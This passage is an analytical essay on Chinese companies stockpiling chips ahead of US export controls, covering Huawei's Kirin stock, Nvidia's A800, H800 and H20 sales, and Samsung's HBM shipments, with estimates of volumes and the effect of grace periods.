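Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, with a new Kirin processor, in August 2023. The analysis firm TechInsights dismantled the phone and found that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, had made the processor. Huawei's phone sales grew that quarter because of the Mate 60 series, according to Counterpoint's figures in IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Global Smartphone Market Reaches its Lowest Q3 Levels in a Decade* (2023). PhoneArena's *Huawei's HiSilicon chip unit shows stunning year-over-year growth in Q3* reported that HiSilicon's revenue was up 178% a year later, helped by cheaper Kirins for mid-range phones. It ranked sixth in the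 world by phone shipments, well below its third place in 2020.

Huawei's stockpile ran out about a year before a domestic substitute was ready. The stockpiled chips also did not help SMIC learn to make their replacements, because that depended on SMIC's machines and engineers.

At most, the stock helped indirectly, by keeping money coming in while Huawei designed new chips. Huawei raised its research spending by 8% in 2020, to 141.9 billion yuan, but it could probably have continued the research without the phone revenue that the stock protected. Although it had 142 billion yuan of debt at the end of that year, it also had 357 billion yuan in cash and short-term investments, enough to fund two and a half years of research at that rate.

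The evidence better supports the view that the stockpile only postponed the loss of Huawei's phone business. Huawei's consumer revenue still grew by 3% in 2020, but its total revenue fell in the last quarter. Neil Shah of Counterpoint told Fortune (2021) that the restrictions could cost Huawei some $30 billion in phone revenue in 2021. The magazine titled Barrett (2021) *Huawei’s plan to stockpile chips didn’t pay off*. Total revenue then fell by 29% in 2021, to 636.8 billion yuan, according to Huawei's *2021 Annual Report*. Part of the fall came from the sale of Honor, but the shortage of parts was one reason for that sale. Net profit rose to 113.7 billion yuan, largely because Huawei sold businesses.

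The stockpile probably helped Huawei's network equipment business more than its phone business. Huawei described its business with telecoms operators as stable in 2021, while phone sales collapsed. A network operator that doubts its supplier can deliver spare parts may switch to another for decades, so a stockpile that keeps such customers can be worth far more than the chips cost. Huawei has not published how many network chips it stored or used, so it is unclear how much of that stability came from the stockpile and how much from the loyalty of Chinese operators.

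## Nvidia A800 and H800 purchases before October 2023

While Huawei was using up its last Kirin chips, the United States extended its chip restrictions from one Chinese company to the whole country. On 26 August 2022, it sent Nvidia a letter requiring a licence to export the A100 and forthcoming H100 to China, Hong Kong and Russia, according to a filing that WorldECR quotes. The A100 was Nvidia's main chip for training AI models, and the H100 was its successor.

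The letter also applied to servers containing these chips and to other Nvidia chips that met thresholds roughly equal to the A100's performance. Nvidia's sales forecast for the quarter, published two days earlier, included about $400 million in sales to China that might now need a licence, Converge Digest reported. That was roughly a tenth of what Nvidia's data-centre business earned that quarter.

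A few days later the government allowed some exceptions. Nvidia could keep developing the H100 in China and could process orders through its Hong Kong facility until 1 September 2023, but it still could not sell the chips to customers in China without a licence, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million* (2022). Tom's Hardware's later *China's ByteDance Has Gobbled Up $1 Billion of Nvidia GPUs for AI* (2023) described a postponement of the ban that let Nvidia make extra shipments. That seems to be a misreading of the exceptions, since Chinese companies had no last chance to stock up on A100s.

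### A limit on how fast chips exchange data

BIS turned the letter into a general rule on 7 October 2022. Under the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) required a licence to send a chip to China if it met both of these conditions:

- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, adding up all its connections except those to memory.
- Its processing score was 4,800 or more. The score is the number of trillions of operations the chip can perform each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.

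A chip that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second scores 4,800, and so does one that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations.

BIS would apply a presumption of denial to most licence applications. The chip controls took effect on 21 October, two weeks after the announcement, and a savings clause allowed goods already in transit on 7 October another month to arrive. Neither the delay nor the clause helped Nvidia's Chinese customers get A100s or H100s, because the August letter had already stopped those sales.

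BIS had good reason to consider the connections between chips as well as their processing power. The largest AI models are too big to train on one chip, so companies split the work among thousands of chips, which must repeatedly exchange results. *Nvidia thought it found a way around U.S. export bans* (Hetzner, 2023) cites the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, as saying that fast connections make chips especially suitable for the large networks that train and run AI models.

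A chip needed a licence only if it met the thresholds for both processing power and connection speed, so Nvidia could sell China a chip with any amount of processing power if its connection was slow enough. The A800, which became public in November 2022, transfers 400 gigabytes per second, compared with the A100's 600, according to a distributor's specifications reported by Reuters. Nvidia said that the chip could not be reprogrammed to exceed the limit. It also said that production had started in the third quarter, so it probably began work on the A800 before BIS published the rule.

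The H800, a version of the H100, followed in March 2023. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were already using it when Nvidia confirmed that it existed, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nvidia tweaks flagship H100 chip for export to China as H800*.

| | A100 | A800 | H100 | H800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data transfer between chips (gigabytes per second) | 600 | 400 | 900 | About half the H100's |
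| Processing score of 4,800 or more | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Licence needed for China from | 26 August 2022 | 23 October 2023 | 26 August 2022 | 23 October 2023 |

Nvidia advertised the H100 figure for the server version. The H800 figure is less certain because it comes from an industry source who spoke to Reuters. Tom's Hardware calculated it as 300 gigabytes per second, which is half of 600, while half of 900 is 450. Both 300 and 450 are well below the limit.

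The A800's slower connection reduced training speed by less than the specifications might suggest. For example, if a training step took eight seconds of calculation and two seconds of data exchange on A100s (these figures are invented), the exchange would take three seconds on A800s, and the whole step would take 11 seconds instead of 10. Good software can reduce the delay further by doing some of the exchange during the calculation. Chinese companies could tolerate this slowdown, so the A800 was well worth buying in bulk.

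### What Chinese companies ordered

In June 2023 the Chinese outlet LatePost reported that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had ordered more than $1 billion of Nvidia chips so far that year. That might equal Nvidia's total commercial orders from China in 2022, according to *Four Chinese Internet Giants Said to Order $5 Billion of Nvidia Chips* (Li, 2023).

Tom's Hardware put ByteDance's total at about 100,000 chips, a mix of A100s and H800s, and said it was unclear how many had arrived. The A100s are hard to explain because Nvidia needed a licence to ship them to China after August 2022, and its finance chief, Colette Kress, said in February 2024 that the US government had not granted one for any restricted product (Fortune, 2024). Either ByteDance received those A100s in 2022 or they were really A800s. Nvidia had begun producing H800s only in March, so it can't have delivered many by June.

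The Financial Times reported a larger figure on 9 August, saying that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, according to a Reuters summary in Inquirer Technology's *China's internet giants order $5 billion of Nvidia chips* (2023). About $1 billion was for some 100,000 A800s due in 2023, or about $10,000 each, and the other $4 billion was for chips due in 2024. ByteDance's orders for 2024 delivery included about 70,000 A800s, worth $700 million.

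ByteDance's $1 billion and the Financial Times total may include some of the same orders, so adding them could count those orders twice. The newspaper also reported that ByteDance had at least 10,000 Nvidia chips in August. If the true number was close to that, ByteDance was still waiting for most of the 100,000 chips it had ordered by June.

On 1 November, *Nvidia wobbles on fear U.S. export rules could force it to cancel* (Lim, 2023) described a Wall Street Journal report that put Chinese orders for 2024 alone at more than $5 billion and named Alibaba, ByteDance and Baidu among the buyers. The comparable figure from August is $4 billion, because the Financial Times total of $5 billion included chips due in 2023. The companies may have ordered another $1 billion or so in the meantime, or the two newspapers' sources may have counted differently.

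### Fear of a ban and demand after ChatGPT

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made Chinese companies want far more AI chips, but the October rule, issued less than two months earlier, had given them reason to doubt the supply. Data Center Dynamics reported that companies were trying to stockpile A800s for fear of new restrictions. It also reported that a Baidu employee had told the Financial Times that the company could not train any large language model without Nvidia's chips.

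These motives reinforce each other, because ChatGPT greatly increased what a company would lose by going without chips. In the earlier example of a $12,000 chip, buying early was worthwhile if the chance of a cut-off exceeded 24%. If the loss from going without triples to $30,000, that threshold falls to 8%. Some of the 2023 purchases probably would not have happened without both motives, and there is no correct way to divide those purchases between the two.

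The timing suggests that ByteDance would have bought heavily anyway. The Wall Street Journal reported in late June that officials were considering a licence requirement that would cover the A800 and might come as early as July. LatePost's report described orders from earlier in the year, so ByteDance had placed most or all of them before the Journal's report. But it already knew about the October 2022 rule and could have guessed that BIS might tighten it.

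Dealers' prices are the best evidence of fear of a ban. In the first half of July 2023, a dealer told the Chinese news site The Paper that the A800's price had risen by 20% to 30% in about a week because news of a possible ban had made everyone reluctant to sell. Bulk buyers were paying more than 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) per chip. Before the rise, the price would have been around 80,000 yuan ($11,000), close to the $10,000 that the large companies seem to have paid. Demand created by ChatGPT can't explain a jump in a single week, since ChatGPT had already been out for seven months.

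Tencent Tech News reported even higher prices in late July, mostly 250,000 to 300,000 yuan and sometimes 500,000. Those figures mix the A800 with the more advanced H800, so they don't show how much the price of either chip had risen. Higher prices also don't prove that companies were buying more, since dealers were holding chips back. In any case, the biggest customers could negotiate directly with Nvidia.

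The $4 billion of orders for 2024 is weaker evidence that buyers feared a ban than it looks, because a company that expects a ban within months gains little from delivery the following year. Customers also had an ordinary reason to order far ahead, since Nvidia was struggling to meet demand everywhere. Early orders might still have helped if a ban approached, by allowing Nvidia to ship them ahead of schedule. Morningstar's *Nvidia* suggested in October that Chinese customers had possibly brought orders forward, but it relied on the same Financial Times report, so it is not independent evidence.

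### A grace period cut from 31 days to six

BIS announced the new rule on 17 October 2023, about 16 weeks after the leak in late June. It replaced the old test with one based on processing performance and performance density, which is performance relative to the size of the chip. A slow connection no longer exempted a chip from the licence requirement.

Nvidia told investors in its *Form 8-K* (2023) the same day that the rule covered the A800 and H800, along with the A100, H100, L40, L40S and RTX 4090. Nvidia expected the rule to take effect in 30 days. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set the date as 17 November, which would have given buyers a 31-day grace period.

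The Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia had already filled its Chinese orders for 2023 and was pushing to deliver some of the 2024 orders before mid-November, when the new export restrictions were due to take effect.

On 23 October, six days after the announcement, the government told Nvidia that the licence requirement applied immediately to its most powerful data-centre chips. These were the A100, A800, H100, H800 and L40S, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023). The RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, was not among them. Nvidia disclosed the change on 24 October. The Federal Register published the rule on 25 October, two days after the ban on A800 sales took effect.

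The government may well have cut the grace period because of the rush to deliver. One commenter on the October 2022 rule had asked BIS for longer delays so that companies could study new rules before having to comply. BIS agreed that delays help with compliance, but replied that six months' notice in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers "substantial time" to acquire chipmaking tools and stockpile parts for supercomputers. It settled on 30 days for most of the 2023 rule, but apparently considered even that too long for the A800 and H800.

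Fox Business' *Nvidia says US sped up export curbs on AI chips* reported that Nvidia told investors the earlier date for the curbs would not meaningfully affect its near-term results. Its Chinese customers were affected immediately, and TechNode (2023) named Tencent and ByteDance among those that could no longer get the chips.

### How much arrived

Nvidia reported in its *Form 8-K* (2023) of 21 November that sales to China and other affected countries of products that now needed a licence had consistently made up about 20% to 25% of data-centre revenue over the previous few quarters. This is the most useful figure for deliveries, but it is only an upper limit for China's share because the other countries included Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam.

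The table applies those percentages to Nvidia's data-centre revenue, in billions of dollars. First-quarter revenue is the annual total in Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2024 Results* minus revenue for the other three quarters.

| Quarter ending | Worldwide data-centre revenue | China and other affected countries (20% to 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 April 2023 | 4.3 | 0.9 to 1.1 |
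| 30 July 2023 | 10.3 | 2.1 to 2.6 |
| 29 October 2023 | 14.5 | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Total | 29.1 | 5.8 to 7.3 |

Chinese companies may therefore have received several billion dollars' worth of restricted chips and systems in these nine months, far more than the $1 billion of A800s that the four large companies had reportedly ordered for 2023. Sales to the Gulf and Vietnam probably can't explain the whole gap. The $1 billion figure left out H800s and smaller buyers, and Nvidia also sells complete systems, which cost more than the chips inside them.

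The accounts can also help estimate excess purchases. Nvidia's sales to the affected countries more than tripled between the first and third quarters, but so did its sales worldwide. If Chinese companies had been rushing to buy while other customers were just expanding, their share of sales should have risen. It could have risen within the range that Nvidia gave. If the share went from 20% to 25% in the last quarter, the excess would be about $0.7 billion.

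This estimate has two problems. Nvidia did not have enough chips for all its customers, so the share partly depends on how it divided them, and Chinese companies may have wanted many more than they got. The starting share is also uncertain. The $400 million in sales that Nvidia thought was at risk in August 2022 would have been only about 10% of data-centre revenue, although the $400 million covered fewer products and only China.

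The filing also contains evidence against a large last-minute delivery of A800s. Sales of Nvidia's Ampere generation of chips, which includes the A800 and A100, fell in the quarter ending in October 2023. Chinese purchases could have risen while customers elsewhere switched to the H100, but a very large surge would probably have shown in Ampere sales. The filing does not rule out a surge in H800s.

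The reported loss of more than $5 billion refers to orders for 2024 that Nvidia might have to cancel. Most of these would probably have missed the original deadline too, so the shortened grace period can account for only a small part of the loss. At last quarter's pace, Nvidia was selling at most $40 million a day to China and the other affected countries, so the 25 lost days were worth up to $1 billion. To deliver $5 billion in the full 31 days, it would have had to ship four times as fast, taking chips from customers elsewhere.

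Nvidia soon found other buyers. Its data-centre revenue rose by another 27% in the quarter to January 2024, to $18.4 billion, even though China's share had fallen to a mid-single-digit percentage (about $0.9 billion if the share was 5%). Chinese companies could not replace the restricted chips as easily, although some later told investors that their stocks would last a while. Nvidia was already shipping other products to China that did not need a licence, and the H20 followed later.

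## High-bandwidth memory purchases before December 2024

The October 2023 rule ended sales of Nvidia's A800 and H800 in China, which gave Chinese companies more reason to buy Chinese-designed AI chips, especially Huawei's Ascend line. These chips need HBM, which Chinese memory makers were only beginning to produce in 2024. The United States did not impose countrywide restrictions on HBM sales to China until December 2024. By then, Chinese companies had been buying large amounts of HBM from Samsung for months.

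### Why Samsung had memory to sell

Wang attributes China's lack of HBM to underinvestment more than to export controls. Demand for HBM was very low for years after SK Hynix began developing it in 2013, and Samsung even disbanded its HBM team in 2019. CXMT also seems to have expected little demand and invested in ordinary memory instead. But Samsung had been mass-producing the second generation, HBM2, since 2016, so it had something to build on when ChatGPT set off the boom in AI chips. CXMT started mass production of HBM2 only around 2024.

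The Reuters article *Chinese firms stockpile high-end Samsung chips as they await new US curbs* (Yang, Potkin and Freifeld, 2024) reported that Chinese companies mostly wanted HBM2E, which was two generations behind HBM3E, the best available. Two of the three companies that could supply it had little to offer them. Micron had stopped selling HBM to China in 2023. SK Hynix, whose main customers include Nvidia, was concentrating on newer memory and had already sold all its HBM for 2024 and nearly all of it for 2025.

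Samsung was struggling to get its newest HBM through Nvidia's qualification tests, according to Wang, so American customers had not reserved its whole output. It could also still make HBM2E, which the leading American chip designers were moving away from. Huawei already used HBM2E in its Ascend chips, so it had a use for memory that Samsung could supply.

### Warnings from early 2024

The nine months of signals that AI Frontiers counts would have begun in about March 2024. The three anonymous sources told Yang and colleagues that Chinese purchases had risen since early 2024. Some buyers may therefore have acted before any public sign of a control on HBM. They had seen the United States restrict AI chips in 2022 and 2023, and could guess that memory might be next.

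One of the sources said that China accounted for about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of 2024. The buyers included Huawei, Baidu, Tencent, satellite manufacturers and the chip-design start-up Haawking. The sources said the size of the stockpile was hard to estimate.

Around the start of August, the warnings became specific enough for buyers to know which product was at risk and roughly when. Reuters reported that officials planned to announce new controls that month, including limits on HBM. The plan also leaked to Bloomberg, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS).

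The announcement came more than three months later than Reuters' sources had expected, which probably let Samsung supply much more HBM. If the rule had been announced in August, Samsung could have delivered only what it had in stock or nearly finished. Memory dies take about three months to make and then need stacking, so the delay gave Samsung time to make at least some HBM to order.

### What the rule covered

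The Bureau of Industry and Security said that China's AI chips relied on imported HBM, and that it was restricting the memory to slow China's efforts to make such chips at home. Its rule of 2 December 2024 restricted HBM with a bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, which included every stack then in production. Exporters had to comply from 31 December.

The rule also applies to Chinese-owned companies in other countries. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* points out that Huawei, for example, cannot take delivery through a subsidiary in Vietnam. HBM already packaged with a processor falls under the separate limits on AI chips, and some sellers later exploited this distinction.

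BIS created an exception for stacks with a density below 3.3. Its conditions make it useless for stockpiling:

- The seller must have its headquarters in the United States or an allied country, and it cannot sell to a distributor.
- The company that designed the finished chip must buy the memory itself, and the seller must ship it straight to the site that will package it.
- The finished chip must, with few exceptions, stay below the limits on AI chips.
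- If the packaging site does not belong to a US or allied company, it must send the finished chips back to the seller, which counts the stacks inside them. The seller has to report any discrepancy of more than 1% that it cannot explain.

The table shows how the two thresholds apply to each generation. The densities, in gigabytes per second per square millimetre, are estimates from The Next Platform's *US Curbs HBM Exports To China*.

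| Generation | Estimated density | Sales to Chinese companies from 31 December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| HBM2 | About 3.1 | Licence needed unless the sale meets the exception's conditions |
| HBM2E | 3.7 to 4.6 | Licence needed |
| HBM3 and HBM3E | Higher | Licence needed |

The Next Platform had to guess the area of an HBM2E stack and used 100 to 125 square millimetres. The fastest HBM2E moves 461 gigabytes per second, so it would qualify for the exception only if a stack measured at least 140 square millimetres.

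CSIS says the controls on the whole of China begin at 3.3, but the rule sets that threshold at 2 and uses 3.3 only as the ceiling for the exception. The difference hardly matters to a company designing AI chips, because the exception does not let it use the memory in those chips. Officials told CSIS they meant to allow sales of HBM2 under strict checks. CXMT was starting to make HBM2 itself, so the exception's ceiling was roughly the level that China's own production had reached.

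The main estimate of the stockpile comes from Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, published by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. They write that the controls applied to "anything more advanced than HBM2E". This is wrong, since HBM2E also needs a licence, as does HBM2 outside the exception. The mistake matters because Chinese companies were buying HBM2E, and they would have had no deadline to beat if BIS had not restricted it. The paper's count of the stacks may still be right, but it needs checking.

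### Where the 13 million stacks come from

Patel and colleagues estimate that China obtained 13 million stacks in all. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them directly, including 7 million between the announcement of the controls and the compliance date. The other figures in the table were calculated from these by subtraction.

| Source of the stacks | Millions |
|---|---|
| Samsung, between announcement and compliance | 7.0 |
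| Samsung, at other times | 4.4 |
| Other suppliers and routes | 1.6 |
| Total | 13.0 |

AI Frontiers gives a different figure for the earlier purchases, reporting that Huawei and Baidu stockpiled 6 million stacks from Samsung before the announcement, in addition to the 7 million. It seems to have subtracted 7 million from the total of 13 million, which would credit Samsung with the 1.6 million stacks that came from other suppliers or by other routes. Some of those stacks may also have reached China after the rule took effect. If Patel and colleagues are right, 4.4 million is the better figure for Samsung's earlier sales. Huawei and Baidu probably did not buy all of those, since Yang and colleagues list other buyers.

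The timing of the 7 million is less clear. Patel and colleagues say that Samsung shipped them in the "1-month gap" between announcement and enforcement, but a few lines later that it exported as much as possible "in that one quarter". The gap was much shorter than a quarter. It lasted 29 days, or 35 on a generous reading of the savings clause, which protected goods aboard a carrier on 6 January.

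The effect of the grace period depends on when Samsung shipped. If it shipped all 7 million after 2 December, BIS could have stopped them all by making the rule binding at once. If it shipped them evenly from October to December, only about 2.2 million left during the grace period, and the other 4.8 million were the result of the long warning. *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo Misfires* (Welch and Schneider, 2024) was already discussing the second possibility on 3 December, when most of the grace period was still to come. Its summary suggests that China's stockpiling may have made the new rules partly obsolete.

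### Samsung's output and South Korea's exports

Samsung would need roughly 90,000 to 110,000 wafers to make 7 million stacks, even if every die worked. This assumes eight memory dies per stack, or 56 million in total, and a die size of 100 to 125 square millimetres, which allows about 500 to 640 dies on a standard wafer. In early 2024, analysts expected Samsung's HBM capacity to reach about 130,000 wafers a month by the end of the year.

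Seven million stacks would therefore be at least two-thirds of a month's output at full planned capacity, at a time when Samsung was also making newer HBM for other customers. Spread over three months, they would take about a quarter of its capacity, which is much more plausible. Samsung could still have shipped them all in December if it had stockpiled finished memory during the autumn. It had good reason to, because it could read the same leaks as its customers.

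South Korea's trade figures show no sign of a burst in chip exports in December. The country's trade ministry reported chip exports of $14.5 billion for the month, up 31.5% from a year earlier, compared with growth of 30.8% in November. AI Frontiers values the 7 million stacks at more than $1 billion, or about $143 each. An extra $1 billion of exports in December would have added around nine percentage points to the growth rate. The figures are only weak evidence against a burst, because they cover every kind of chip and every destination, and a fall in other sales could have hidden the increase.

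Samsung's results fit a rush spread over the whole quarter. In January 2025, it told investors that its HBM revenue had nearly doubled from the third quarter of 2024 to the fourth, and that it expected a fall in the first quarter of 2025, partly because of US export controls. But Samsung also sold more HBM3E to customers outside China in late 2024, so the Chinese purchases can explain only part of the rise.

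Samsung's sales in China earlier in the year are a less helpful guide to HBM purchases. Che reported in *China spends big on Samsung, SK Hynix chips in first half* that Samsung's revenue from China rose by 82% in the first half of 2024, to 32.35 trillion won ($24.1 billion), while SK Hynix's rose by 122%. The market research firm TrendForce suggested that HBM may have been a major contributor.

The prices make that unlikely. At $143 each, all 4.4 million of Samsung's earlier stacks would have brought in about $0.6 billion, or 6% of the roughly $11 billion increase. Samsung's figure also includes phones and home appliances, and the price of ordinary memory had recovered strongly from a 2023 slump. HBM is such a small part of Samsung's business in China that even a very large rush to buy it would barely change the total.

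Wang's estimate seems to contradict a surge at the end of the year, but he published it in December 2024, too early to include all of that month's deliveries. He puts China's share of Samsung's HBM revenue at 20% for 2024, compared with the 30% that Yang and colleagues' source gave for the first half. If Samsung's total HBM revenue doubled from the first half to the second, China's share would have fallen to 15% in the second half, and its purchases would have been the same in both halves.

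Some evidence supports a stockpile of several million stacks. Industry sources told CSIS in early 2025 that Huawei had enough HBM for at least a full year of its planned production. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei would ship 653,000 Ascend 910C chips in 2025. At eight stacks per chip, those chips alone would use 5.2 million stacks. The two accounts may not be independent, because CSIS draws on SemiAnalysis's work elsewhere and both rely on people in the same industry.

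This evidence makes it plausible that Samsung shipped several million stacks to China in the last quarter of 2024. The claim that it shipped 7 million in 29 days is much weaker. Samsung would have needed a very large stock of finished memory on 2 December, and nothing in the export figures supports the claim.

### How much was fear of a cut-off

Growth in demand could explain most of Chinese companies' A800 purchases. It is a much weaker explanation for their HBM purchases, because they bought so much HBM relative to the number of chips that needed it.

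Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025. At eight stacks per chip, an overestimate because the simpler 910B needs fewer, Huawei would use 6.4 million stacks in 2025, or 1.6 million a quarter. Doubling that to allow for all other Chinese buyers gives 3.2 million a quarter. If Samsung delivered 7 million stacks in the last quarter of 2024, at least 3.8 million were excess purchases. If it delivered them in a single month, the excess was nearly 6 million.

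These figures depend on the estimate of 7 million. If the true number for the quarter was 3 million, ordinary purchases at the higher rate could account for all 3 million, but only if Chinese companies were already buying for the following year's production.

Wang estimates that Chinese AI chips accounted for about 1% of the world's HBM consumption in 2024. If Samsung had 40% of the world market, the 20% of its HBM revenue that came from China equaled 8% of worldwide sales, so Chinese companies would have bought about eight times as much HBM as went into their AI chips. Some of the rest went to other users, such as satellite manufacturers, and shares of revenue don't exactly match shares of consumption. Even so, the size of the gap suggests that Chinese companies stockpiled most of the memory.

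Huawei had particularly good reason to stockpile HBM. Government officials told CSIS that Huawei had obtained more than 2 million Ascend dies made by TSMC, and all of them needed memory. HBM is also cheap compared with the chips that use it. Eight stacks at $143 each cost about $1,100, while a modern AI chip can sell for tens of thousands of dollars.

Suppose holding eight stacks for a year costs 30% of their price, or about $340, and going without them would cost Huawei $5,000 in lost profit on one chip. Buying a year early would then be worthwhile if the risk of a cut-off was above 7%. After the August leaks, no buyer could reasonably have thought the risk was that low. Obsolescence was also less of a worry than usual, because Huawei had designed its chips around HBM2E and had little hope of getting anything better.

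Companies also had reasons to buy HBM other than stockpiling, especially early in the year. Customers had turned to Huawei after losing access to the A800 and H800, and a company planning to make more Ascend chips would have bought more HBM even without any threat to the supply. The 30% share in the first half of 2024 therefore reflects both growth and stockpiling. Yang and colleagues' sources described the purchases as preparation for US curbs but gave no estimate of what the companies would have bought otherwise.

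### Korean memory inside Huawei's chips

Samsung and SK Hynix say they stopped selling to Huawei after the export controls of 2020, according to Particle.news' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips*, a digest of press reports. But their memory has since been found in Huawei's best AI chip, the Ascend 910C. TechInsights (2025) announced in August 2025 that it had completed its first analyses of the chip, and it later found parts from TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix in several samples, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). Particle.news reports that the memory from both Korean companies was HBM2E.

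The teardowns confirm that Huawei was using Samsung's HBM2E in its Ascend chips, as one of Yang and colleagues' sources had said a year earlier. They also show that some of the 1.6 million stacks from other sources could have come from SK Hynix. They do not show when Huawei got the memory or from whom.

HBM2E went into mass production only in 2020, the year direct sales to Huawei stopped, so Huawei could have bought very little of it before the cut-off, and certainly not millions of stacks. If the suppliers' statements are true, nearly all of Huawei's HBM2E must have come through other companies.

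Patel and colleagues say that Samsung sold the memory to Chinese customers, who passed it on to Huawei. CSIS's industry sources said that most of Huawei's stock came from Samsung, "potentially via shell companies". The evidence of indirect purchasing is better for Huawei's processor dies, which analysts believe it obtained from TSMC through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. That way around the 2020 rule makes a similar arrangement for memory more credible, but it does not establish which of Samsung's customers took part or whether Samsung knew.

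Whether a purchase was legal also depended on whether the buyer was Huawei or another customer of its suppliers. It is doubtful that Huawei could acquire HBM legally in the months between the leak and the rule, though CSIS writes that it had ample time to do so. The August 2020 rule already required a licence to sell Huawei almost any chip made with American equipment, whether directly or knowingly through another company. Samsung and SK Hynix make all their chips with such equipment, as CSIS notes.

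Baidu and Tencent could buy HBM freely for their own use until the end of 2024, but Huawei could not. The December rule affected Huawei by requiring Samsung to get a licence to sell HBM2E to any Chinese company, including one that might secretly be buying for Huawei.

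## Nvidia H20 purchases before April 2025

Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese buyers after the October 2023 rule ended sales of the A800 and H800 to them. In the first three months of 2025, Chinese companies reportedly ordered at least $16 billion worth of H20s, almost as much as Nvidia's total revenue from China in the previous year. Nvidia had delivered roughly a third of that amount when the US government stopped the sales on 9 April.

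### A slow processor with fast memory

Because the October 2023 rule had dropped the limit on connection speed, Nvidia made the H20 by keeping the H100's basic Hopper design and cutting its processing power by about 85%. The H20's processing score was 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which a chip of its density would have needed a licence, or at least advance notice to the government.

| | H100 | H20 |
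|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | 989 | 148 |
| Processing score | About 15,800 | 2,368 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 80 | 96 |
| Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | 3,350 | 4,000 |
| Data transfer between chips (gigabytes per second) | 900 | 900 |

The H20 is a poor chip for training large models. Nikkei Asia's *ByteDance, Alibaba, and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips* puts its power at a tenth of the H100's for training and a fifth for running finished models. The figure for running models depends heavily on how many people are using the chip at once.

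A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip has to read the model from memory for each token. A model with 70 billion parameters, the numbers it learned in training, can fill 70 gigabytes. An H20 can read that much in 17.5 milliseconds and an H100 in 21, while either chip can do the arithmetic for one token in less than half a millisecond. With a single user, both chips therefore spend nearly all their time reading from memory, and the H20 is faster, writing up to 57 tokens a second compared with up to 48 for the H100.

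With many users, the H100 produces more tokens than the H20, because a chip can read the model once and then do the arithmetic for everyone. In this example, processor speed starts to limit the H20 at about 37 users and the H100 at about 295. At full load, the H100 produces nearly seven times as many tokens. The real gap is often smaller, because each chip also has to read a separate record of every user's conversation, which takes more memory bandwidth.

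The H20 also became more attractive to Chinese companies after 31 December 2024 because it came with 96 gigabytes of HBM3, which Samsung could no longer sell them separately without a licence.

### Preparations in 2024 and the AI Diffusion Rule

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent began preparing in 2024 for possible US restrictions on the H20, according to Nikkei Asia's sources. Nvidia had launched the chip only in the first half of that year. The companies had already lost access to the A100 and then the A800, so they had reason to fear restrictions on the H20 even without a leak.

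Nvidia sold about a million H20s in 2024 for $12 billion, eWeek reported, and its quarterly revenue from customers billed in China rose from $2.5 billion to $5.4 billion between April and October. According to heise online's *Chinese companies order more H20 chips from Nvidia for DeepSeek*, Chinese companies at first rejected Nvidia's export chips and accepted them only with the rise of DeepSeek. Given the 2024 sales, that can be true only of the H20's first months on the market.

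On 15 January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world and sorted countries into three tiers. Companies had until 15 May to comply. The rule covered Nvidia's best-selling chips, such as the H200 and GB200, but not the H20.

The rule could still have encouraged Chinese companies to buy H20s, though there is no direct evidence that it changed their orders. It would have limited how many advanced chips other countries could import, leaving less foreign computing power for Chinese companies to rent, and it showed that the United States was still tightening its controls. Chinese companies wanted their chips by the end of May, about two weeks after the compliance date, which suggests they were not trying to beat that deadline. The Trump administration announced in May that it would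 rescind the rule.

### DeepSeek and the first-quarter orders

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. R1 reasons at length before it answers, so it generates many tokens for each question. It was free to download, and Tencent began adding DeepSeek's models to its messaging app, WeChat, in February.

On 25 February, Reuters' *Nvidia's H20 chip orders jump as Chinese firms adopt DeepSeek's AI models* cited six people who linked a surge in H20 orders to demand for DeepSeek's models. By then buyers also had a more specific reason to worry, because news reports in late January had described American officials discussing limits on the H20. Those reports came about ten weeks before the restrictions were announced.

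H20 supplies seem to have run short in March. Reuters' *China's H3C warns of Nvidia AI chip shortage amid surging demand* described a notice from H3C, a Chinese server maker, that its H20 stock was nearly gone and new shipments were due by mid-April. H3C later denied issuing the notice. Companies that feared sanctions may have caused the shortage by over-ordering, according to Nikkei Asia reporting summarised in Wccftech's *Chinese Tech Giants Ordered More Than $12 Billion Of NVIDIA’s H20*.

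On 2 April, a week before the government acted, the technology news site The Information reported that Chinese companies had ordered at least $16 billion worth of H20s since the start of the year. It noted that the orders would be a windfall for Nvidia only if the chips arrived before any new restrictions.

### The letter of 9 April

The US government told Nvidia on 9 April that the H20 now needed an export licence, and on 14 April that the requirement would last indefinitely, according to the company's quarterly filing (Nvidia, 2025). Nvidia made both messages public on 15 April, so it knew about the requirement for six days while many of its customers may not have.

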